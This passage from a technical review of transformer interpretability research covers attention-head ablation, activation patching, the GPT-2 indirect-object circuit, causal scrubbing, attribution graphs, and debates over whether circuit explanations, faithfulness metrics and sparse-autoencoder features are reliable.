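NLP researchers had started to intervene on transformers in the same year as the dispute. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads by setting their outputs to zero. In their translation model, removing a single head significantly changed translation quality for only eight of the encoder's 96 heads, and for four of those eight, quality improved. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads together, and 40% of BERT's, before performance noticeably suffered. Heads evidently compensate for one another, so removing them one at a time underestimates their collective effect.

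Elena Voita and colleagues (2019) gave each head a gate and penalized open gates, so that training determined which heads were removed. Their English-to-Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU points after 38 of its 48 encoder heads were removed. The heads that survived longest mostly had recognisable roles, such as reading from a neighbouring word, following a grammatical relation or picking out rare words. By contrast, Kadem and Zheng report that the heads reading from neighbouring words were among the least important.

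Voita and colleagues had identified these roles largely from where each head put its highest weight, so attention patterns were a decent guide to which heads mattered. But they kept training the model as they removed heads, so it could adapt, the same weakness as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's retrained networks. Removing a head also removes both its attention pattern and the information it copies. Neither study could therefore show whether a particular heatmap faithfully explained a particular output.

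An output of zero may also be unlike anything the later layers received in training. Activation patching avoids part of this problem by borrowing a value from another input. To find out which parts of a model keep track of a name, for example, a researcher would

1. run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and record its score for "Mary",
2. run it on a similar sentence with other names and save its internal values,
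3. run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output with the saved one, and see how far the score moves.

Patching partly answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to attention weights that no trained network had computed, because the model itself produced the borrowed value. But the combination of that value with the model's other activations may never occur naturally. Nothing suggests that researchers developed patching in response to the objection.

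Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first use of patching on neural networks to two 2020 papers, by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues. In his popular guide to mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda instead credited a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models. He counted patching as mechanistic but not that paper, which Saphra and Wiegreffe take as a sign that the label "mechanistic" had come to describe a community more than a method.

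### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) used these tools to explain how GPT-2 small, a real language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", because "John" is already the giver. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of their test sentences. On average, the right name's score was 3.56 higher, which makes it about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

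Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output. They replaced each head's output with what the same head produced on a sentence of the same form but with three different names, and let the change reach the final scores only by the direct route. This identified a few heads late in the model. They then did the same for earlier heads, along the paths leading to those late heads, and continued towards the input. The resulting circuit, a set of components that together perform the task, has 26 heads.

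| Type of head | Number | Where it reads from | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Marks the name as a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2 | From the word after the first "John" to "John" | Records which name came before |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Marks the repeat by another route |
| Subject-inhibition | 4 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
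| Name mover | 3 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Varies | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Attention patterns were still part of the evidence. The name movers gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.59, and the weight they gave a name correlated above 0.8 with how much they raised its score. But Wang and colleagues also tested the other half of the head, the OV circuit, on its own. Given a name, the name movers' OV circuits returned the same name among their top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching had already shown that the heads' output affected the answer. Together, the three results mean the claim that these heads copy the name they attend to is well supported, and the heatmap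 then shows which name they copied.

The negative name movers show why a heatmap alone is not enough. Like the name movers, they attend to "Mary", so their heatmaps look similar, but they lower the model's score for "Mary" instead of raising it. They are a real example of the two heads with weights of 0.8 described above.

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the difference between the two names' scores fell by only about 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over the copying. Someone who had only removed the name movers would have concluded that they hardly mattered. Erasure tests can miss a word's importance for the same reason. If a review contains both "funny" and "tender", erasing one may barely change the prediction because the other still marks the review as positive.

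### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. For a set of parts, $F$ is the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong names when only those parts work normally and every other head's output is replaced by its average over sentences with three different names.

| Criterion | What should hold |
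|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$ |
| Completeness | For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, $F(C\setminus K)$ is close to $F(M\setminus K)$ |
| Minimality | For every head $v$ in the circuit, there is a set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ changes $F$ a lot |

The circuit did well on faithfulness, with an average difference of 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56. For minimality, Wang and colleagues found a suitable set $K$ for each of the 26 heads, although some of the effects were small. The definition of minimality has to allow for sets because a backup head has no visible effect until the name movers are removed.

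Completeness was the hardest criterion to satisfy. The circuit and the full model behaved similarly when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, from both. But when they searched for sets whose removal would make the two differ most, the difference reached 3.09, which is most of the original effect. Those sets mixed heads of several types and had no obvious interpretation. So the circuit omits something that the model can use, but this test does not identify it.

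Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit that shows why faithfulness isn't enough. It left out the backup heads and the negative name movers, and its score came within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But it failed on completeness because, unlike the model, it couldn't do the task once its name movers were removed. The negative heads lower the score, so leaving them out may have helped the smaller circuit come so close.

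These criteria have much the same form as the scores that DeYoung and colleagues had defined for highlighted words in 2019. Keeping only the circuit corresponds to sufficiency. If $K$ is the entire circuit, completeness requires the rest of the model to fail at the task, which is comprehensiveness. Testing every subset goes further than either, and it would expose an explanation that names one of two interchangeable causes. The similarity of form is obvious, but it isn't evidence that Wang and colleagues took the criteria from there. (Later work found that the scores can depend heavily on how one replaces the rest of the network.)

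Jain and Wallace asked whether an attention heatmap is the right explanation of a single prediction. Wang and colleagues explain how GPT-2 handles one type of sentence, averaged over many examples. Their explanation is easier to test, but it is narrower than an account of how GPT-2 uses attention in general. Their circuit could also match the model closely on average and still be wrong about some of the sentences.

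### Causal scrubbing

Later in 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more general test called causal scrubbing. A researcher specifies which information each part of the model is supposed to use. Any two inputs that match on that information should be interchangeable for that part. The test swaps in values from such inputs throughout the model and measures how much performance drops.

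If a duplicate-token head records only where the earlier copy of a name was, then replacing its output for "John" with its output from a sentence about Anna and Peter, with the repeated name in the same positions, should not make the model do worse. If the model does do worse, the head must also have passed along something else, perhaps the name itself.

Researchers can report the result as a share of performance recovered. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0 normally and 3.0 with values from random inputs. An error of 2.2 after scrubbing means the hypothesis recovers 80% of the difference. When Chan and colleagues tested the simple description of induction heads this way, it recovered well under half of the difference, while a more detailed description recovered most of it. The two-step account above therefore seems correct but incomplete.

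Causal scrubbing improves on ordinary removal because it tests what a part does as well as whether it matters. A bad score is good evidence against a hypothesis, but a good score supports it only weakly unless the hypothesis was specific enough to fail. For example, the hypothesis that every part uses everything permits no swaps, so it recovers 100% without explaining anything. A good score can also result from errors in opposite directions cancelling in the average. Geiger and colleagues had been developing a closely related approach, causal abstraction, which also swaps internal values to test whether a simpler model accurately describes a network.

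### Attribution graphs and the missing half

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a lot of manual work and covered only one type of sentence. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic presented attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, a more or less automatic way to trace how a large model produces a single output. They approximate the model's MLP layers with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. The graph's nodes are the features active on one text, and its edges show how strongly each feature contributes to later ones.

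In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph runs from features for "Dallas" to features for "Texas", and from there to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Like a heatmap, an attribution graph explains one output for one text, but the researchers checked this one by intervening on the model. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the texts they tried.

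To make the contributions add up, they froze the attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues had done. Suppose a feature with strength $a_s$ and direction $d_s$ at position $j$ contributes through one head to a later feature at position $i$, whose input direction is $e_t$. The direct contribution is

$$a_s\;A_{ij}\;\big(e_t^\top W_OW_V\,d_s\big).$$

The graph explains everything in this product except $A_{ij}$, which it takes as given. It can show what information moved from "Texas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to that position.

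For some texts, freezing attention leaves out the main step. Sawant and Krejčí illustrate induction with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later comes to "Aunt" again. A graph with frozen attention would show features for "Sally" leading to the prediction "Sally", which is true but not very helpful. It would not show that the model went back to that name because the two occurrences of "Aunt" match. Such a graph shows what information attention moved but doesn't explain the attention weights, which were all that the heatmaps of 2019 showed.

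Ameisen and colleagues named this as a limitation, and Anthropic soon began to work on it. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of features and to add this information to the graphs. The formula for the weights makes such an explanation possible. Before softmax, the score is a product of the vectors at two positions, so if each vector is approximately a sum of features, the score is approximately a sum over pairs:

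$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j\approx\sum_{s,t}a_s\,b_t\;d_s^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,d_t.$$

Here $a_s$ and $b_t$ are the strengths of the features at positions $i$ and $j$. For "Aunt Sally", the pair "this word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt" should have a large term.

Such sums are hard to read. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms. Softmax also compares each score with those of all the other positions, so a term that is equally large everywhere has no effect on the weights. Explaining why a head read from "Sally" therefore requires explaining why it didn't read from somewhere else. By April 2026, tools for this analysis were spreading beyond Anthropic. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced circuit tracing with attention on Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability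 research.

A single head may also not be the right thing to explain. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that one head can serve several unrelated purposes, and conclude that interpreting single heads works no better than interpreting single neurons. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues shared early work on possible attention superposition, in which a model spreads its attention features across several heads. They asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. If these results hold, a correct account of one head's pattern could still describe a mixture of several operations, or only part of one.

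Researchers still look at attention patterns, but increasingly over many texts. Elhage and colleagues had already cautioned that a pattern on one paragraph was weak evidence of what a head does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for investigating attention heads, modelled on earlier displays of how a neuron or feature behaves across the full range of data. In the 2019 exchange of blog posts, one of the critics had asked why anyone would show heatmaps for a handful of examples if the component behind them was what mattered, and such a display at least shows how that component behaves.

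## Whether circuits are unique and their tests reliable, 2022 to 2026

Researchers routinely test circuits by intervening on the model, which gives circuits a clear advantage over attention heatmaps. But the objections of 2019 apply to these tests too. From 2023 on, researchers found that a network can contain many circuits that pass the same test, that a patch can work through a path the model doesn't normally use, and that a circuit's score depends on how the tester disables the rest of the network. They mostly did so without citing the dispute over attention.

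### How many circuits fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can meet the field's own criteria. They used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible sub-network on its own, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to label each unit in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network.

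They also searched in the other direction, starting from two known ways of building XOR out of simpler gates and looking for units that could hold the intermediate results. To test a candidate, they replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm with the value from a different input, replaced the matching activations in the network with those from that same input, and checked whether the two outputs agreed. The share of tests in which they agreed is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Both algorithms had placements with a perfect score, 159 in total.

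Méloux and colleagues describe in detail a second XOR network, in which one circuit has 24 readings. One of its units is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. If only the highest level of activity counts as 1, the unit is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. If the top two levels count as 1, it is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. In half of the readings, this unit is the NAND gate and its neighbour is the NOR gate, and in the other half the labels are swapped.

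Some of this conflict comes from the rule that every unit must be a yes-or-no gate. The unit has three levels, so both labels are correct but incomplete. Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. The circuits also only had to produce the right outputs, whereas Wang and colleagues had also tested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 for completeness and minimality. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that even choosing the simplest circuits left more than one explanation.

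As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because less of the network was idle. A language model is far bigger than these networks but is also trained to do far more, so the toy results don't show which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they had made those layers about as small as the toy networks.

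Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to Jain and Wallace, that an explanation can exist without being the only one, can also be made about circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts the model's behaviour or helps people to control it. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so even a mature science may not single out one account. However, this comparison makes circuits look more alike than they are, because two circuits agree only on the tests that someone has run. If only one of them includes a particular unit, they suggest different results from disabling that unit in the full network.

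*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which comes from the same French research unit and has since had a revision in 2026, puts this in general terms. It treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that has to answer questions $q$ about the network, and defines its error as the average

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to }q,\ \text{explanation's answer to }q)\big],$$

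where $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. When some candidate answers everything perfectly, extra questions can only break ties, never create them. Take the two programs from earlier that look for "funny" or "tender" from opposite ends of a review. Questions about their outputs leave them tied on every review, but a question about which word each program stopped at separates them.

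Asking more questions about a network doesn't always narrow the possible explanations to one. If a network has two paths that can each produce the answer, as GPT-2 seems to with its name movers and their backups, an account of only one is incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits, which seems right, though nobody can list them all for a large model.

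Méloux and colleagues took the idea of identifiability from statistics. They cite no papers from the attention dispute, although critics of attention as explanation had also argued that different attention weights can give the same output.

### Mappings that do the network's work

Another weakness of the search that starts from an algorithm is that its result depends on how complicated a mapping researchers allow between the network and the algorithm. They usually train a rotation that expresses an internal vector in new coordinates, replace some of these coordinates with the ones from another input, and then rotate the vector back. But the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, doesn't require the mapping to be a rotation or even linear.

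Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is uninformative without such a limit. If the mapping can be any reversible function, then under a few further assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that every layer retains enough information to tell all the inputs apart and can still lead to any of the possible outputs.

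These two assumptions roughly explain why the result holds. A flexible enough mapping can recover the input from the internal vector and compute the algorithm's intermediate values. After a swap, it can search for a vector that makes the later layers give the answer the algorithm would have given. The network can therefore pass the test even if the mapping is doing the computation.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can also happen in practice. They tried to map a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task onto models from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. When the mapping was a small reversible network, IIA was 100% even for untrained models with random parameters. They could also fit the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task, though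 less accurately. When the mapping was a rotation, IIA came close to 100% only for the fully trained model, and it roughly followed the model's accuracy during training.

Most of the published studies use linear mappings, so this result does not refute them. The theorem also shows only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. In an experiment with a small network, the IIA for one of three algorithms stayed at about 50% with every kind of mapping, which Sutter and colleagues attributed to the mapping's limited size. In a separate experiment, they tested their mapping on names that had not appeared in its training data, and the IIA was low, so testing on new names is an easy and useful check. Another check is to compare the IIA with the model's own accuracy. Even with rotations, the IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which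 suggests that the rotation had learned part of the task.

Researchers can avoid the problem by allowing only rotations, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, and how networks store information is one of the things interpretability researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear assumption because of their own results, but admit they can't justify it formally. They compare their dilemma to an older debate about probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal vectors. A powerful probe can learn the property by itself, so its success may be weak evidence about the network. Tiago Pimentel, one of Sutter's colleagues on the paper, had written several papers in the debate about probes. They don't cite any papers from the debate about attention.

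### Patches that open an unused path

Even a linear mapping can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, gave an example small enough to work out by hand. A network turns its input $x$ into three hidden values and then into an output:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x.$$

The network copies its input, and the copy travels through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ also equals the input but has no effect on the output. The value $h_2$ would affect the output, but it is always 0. Now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The sum of the two values has to rise from 1 to 5, and the patch splits the increase equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is

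$$0\cdot 3+2\cdot 2+1\cdot 1=5.$$

Patching $h_3$ also gives 5. The patch along the direction between $h_1$ and $h_2$ works by setting $h_2$ to 2, which no input ever does. The output doesn't show this, so anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that the direction carries the input. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to values that no network had computed therefore applies again when only part of a vector is borrowed, even though the network did compute that part.

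Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They trained two directions to carry the order of the two names, so that patching along either one would make the model choose the wrong name. One direction was in the residual stream, and the other was in an MLP layer that, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes little to the task. They split each direction into a part that later components can read and a part that those components ignore.

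The shift in the table is the percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong name that is removed by the patch. At 100% the two names are level on average, and above 100% the wrong name leads.

| Part replaced | MLP layer: shift | MLP layer: answers flipped | Residual stream: shift | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
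| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the residual stream, removing the ignored part makes little difference. In the MLP layer, removing it eliminates most of the effect, and replacing the whole layer even makes the model slightly more confident. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on its output, which leaves plenty of room for such directions. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the layer had learned to represent the order of the names.

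They also patched facts in a larger GPT-2, for example so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and again the effect disappeared without the ignored part. They advise researchers to search for directions in the residual stream, which later components have to read from, and to look for evidence beyond a change in the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had invented the method used to find the directions, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They rejected the word "illusion", arguing that hidden values naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so a real representation will usually have an ignored part too. As in 2019, the argument first appeared in a blog post, and the two sides helped each other. Geiger had helped to write parts of the original paper, and Makelov and his two co-authors commented on a draft of the reply.

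Wu and colleagues argue that even $h_3$, the obviously correct direction in the toy network, fails the test. Removing the part of the direction that the output ignores leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 along that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length, while Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1. With the length corrected, the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that the correction would make the gap larger, but in this example it closes the gap. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same correction, because the toy network has only one output number and the patch then replaces everything that number depends on. So the toy network can't show whether the test works. The residual-stream results are better evidence that it does, since a direction with other evidence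 in its favour passed.

The objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets more than 90% of them right, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components of a circuit usually contribute to the same signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the right name's lead matters even if the answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues counter with the example of a probability that falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, which also counts as a shift of about 50%. But GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a shift of 46.7% would reduce that to roughly 6 or 7 to 1, which isn't trivial.

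Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only force the other answer.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, nearly the same as before. The two sides agree on the measurements but interpret them differently. Wu and colleagues conclude that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues had found that the part of the trained direction that later components can't use clearly separates the two orders, so the layer does contain the information. Méloux and colleagues later wrote that the debate was resolved once people were clear about the purpose of an explanation. Being clear about purpose helps someone who only wants to control the model, but a claim about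 what a layer does in an ordinary run can still be false.

Wang and colleagues had named particular heads in the original circuit that pass on the order of the names. In their reply, Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of less than 20% with two of these heads, the most important in their layer, and needed most of the layer's other heads to reach a high IIA. This suggests that more heads take part than the circuit includes.

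Neither side cites Jain and Wallace, but Makelov and colleagues cite the randomisation checks by Adebayo and colleagues, so their warning draws on the work on images.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

Circuit researchers use "faithfulness" in a narrower sense than Jacovi and Goldberg, to mean how well a circuit reproduces the model's output when the rest of the network is disabled, or "ablated". By this measure, Wang and colleagues' circuit preserved 87% of the right name's lead. But ablation involves many decisions, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six of them in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

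| Decision | Some of the options | Wang and colleagues' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons, features | Heads |
| What to replace | A part's whole output, one connection, an entire path | Whole output |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, a value from another input | Average |
| Positions in the text | All or only some | Some |
| Direction of the test | Damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one | Damage |
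| Where to intervene | Inside the circuit or outside it | Outside |

Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same choices about how to test a circuit. When they varied these choices for three published circuits, seemingly minor changes often altered the scores significantly. Wang and colleagues, for example, had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. Replacing a head's output changes the input to every later component, while replacing a connection changes the input to only one, so the two methods test different claims.

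The same circuit can get very different scores depending on the replacement value alone. As a made-up example, suppose the right answer leads by 4, with 3 coming from the circuit and 1 from a head outside it. That head contributes 0.8 on average over similar sentences, and −1 on a sentence with the opposite answer. If the tester replaces the head's output with the average, the lead is 3.8 and the circuit scores 95%. The score is 75% if the tester uses zero, and 50% with the value from the opposite sentence.

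The choice of ablation also determines what the circuit has to explain. Replacing activations with their average over many sentences about people giving things to each other removes what differs between the sentences but keeps the information that a name should come next. The circuit then has to explain which name the model predicts, but not why it predicts a name. Replacing activations with zeros would require the circuit to explain both. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that different ablations define different tasks. They don't recommend one correct method, but ask researchers to be clearer about what they claim for a circuit. This is reasonable, but it means that a figure like 87% is hard to interpret without the details of the test.

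Faithfulness scores can also fall well outside the expected range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48, or 348%, for a circuit in the smallest Pythia model it tested for faithfulness, and only 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. A circuit can beat the full model if it leaves out parts that work against the answer, like the negative name movers in GPT-2. The score also depended on which parts of the model were kept intact whether or not they qualified for the circuit. An earlier study had kept the first few layers, while the 2024 paper kept only the embeddings and the first layer for the Pythia model.

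This problem had already come up in studies of text explanations. Ju and colleagues had found that the best importance measure changed with the way they deleted or replaced words. The clearest sign of direct influence is that Miller and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg for the idea that faithfulness is a matter of degree. That idea came out of the attention dispute, but Miller and colleagues had to work out separately how much the ablation affects the score.

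### Null hypotheses and a common benchmark

Even with a fixed ablation, it is unclear how high a circuit must score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the usual expectations of a circuit into statistical tests. The tests check how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts.

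They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into a model by hand, fitted the ideal. The circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The synthetic circuits are a useful control because they show that the standards can be met. They may also be an unfairly easy case, since nothing in particular makes a trained model use separate components for each task.

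*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that almost any method could compare its results with those from a model with random parameters. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. In a similar demonstration, a BERT model with random parameters processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its internal activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment, and a probe could predict the sentiment better than chance.

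The correlations would probably disappear after the standard correction, as the paper says. A probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random networks still pass on some information about the words they receive. The remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on random versions of it, and to report a finding only if the trained network clearly stands out. With $B$ random versions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to get below 0.05. Other comparisons, such as shuffled labels or a single randomised layer, can take even less compute. When the paper applied this kind of test to probes, some apparent discoveries vanished and the remaining effects became much smaller.

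This test adds a significance level to Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 check. The paper cites them but not Jain and Wallace. The test would catch Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings, which worked just as well on random models. It wouldn't help choose among 85 circuits that all work in the same trained network, and the paper calls beating a random network a low bar.

The 2026 revision adds that the problem now also appears in models that reason in internal vectors instead of written text. It cites new studies in which these "latent thoughts" often did not cause the answers they seemed to explain.

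*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, aims to let researchers compare methods directly, instead of each group testing its own method in its own way. Its results support attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a model contributes to the output, and cast doubt on using sparse autoencoders to locate variables that researchers already know about. The paper calls MIB a "living benchmark", meant to be extended as the field changes.

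A shared benchmark makes scores comparable, which addresses much of Miller and colleagues' complaint. But the chosen ablation may not suit every question, and two different circuits could still get the same score. Hsia and colleagues' work on text explanations is another reason for caution, because they greatly raised scores on an established benchmark without changing any of the explanations.

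## Whether sparse autoencoders beat simple baselines, 2023 to 2026

An attribution graph can be no better than its features, which usually come from a sparse autoencoder or a similar model. Researchers compared these features with features from random networks, linear classifiers, and features from retrained autoencoders. The results were poor enough that Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its plans.

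### From vectors to labelled features

A single neuron in a language model tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, so reading neurons one at a time reveals little. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because networks store more features than they have dimensions, giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an internal vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

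$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In the original design, training lowers the quantity

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the vector. The second penalizes feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A later design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations.

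A sparse autoencoder might have three features, with the directions (1, 0) for "law", (0, 1) for "France" and (0.6, 0.8) for "French law". It can rebuild the vector $x=(3,4)$ exactly as 3 × "law" plus 4 × "France", or as 5 × "French law". The activations add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the sparsity penalty is lower for "French law" alone. The "law" feature then stays at zero even though the text is about law. Researchers call this absorption, and because of it, an inactive feature doesn't show that the concept is missing.

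Real autoencoders have far too many features to label by hand, so researchers show a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask it for a short description. They then test the description by having a language model use it to predict which other texts activate the feature.

Early sparse autoencoders found features that were easy to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states its main finding in its title. Other early work, on a small model, found features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Anthropic later amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one of its models, which then kept bringing up the bridge in its answers. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model would never lie.

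These labels have better support than the heatmaps of 2016 did, because researchers have tested them on new texts. But the tests show only that a description fits the feature, not that the model uses the feature or that the feature depends on the model's training. Amplifying a feature gives causal evidence, but only about the effects of amplifying it.

### Readable features from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the 2018 randomisation checks to sparse autoencoders. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and judged whether marked words in a text activated each feature.

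In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, so a readable feature is poor evidence that a model has learned anything. The gap was wider in small models. This agrees with a 2023 test by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a trained one-layer transformer and a random one scored differently.

A random network still gives a word the same starting vector every time it occurs, and its later layers don't erase all information about the word. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to a single word, and such a feature is very easy to describe. In a control that supports this explanation, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

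Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but in random models it did not. So the autoencoders found something different in trained models that the usual score did not reflect. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from training.

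In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. In one version they froze the feature directions at random values, and in another they froze the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

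Their abstract reports that these baselines match ordinary autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The match is closest for the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with an unrelated direction that it has learned. The completely frozen versions did worse on most measures:

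| Measure | Ordinary | Soft-frozen directions | Frozen directions | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

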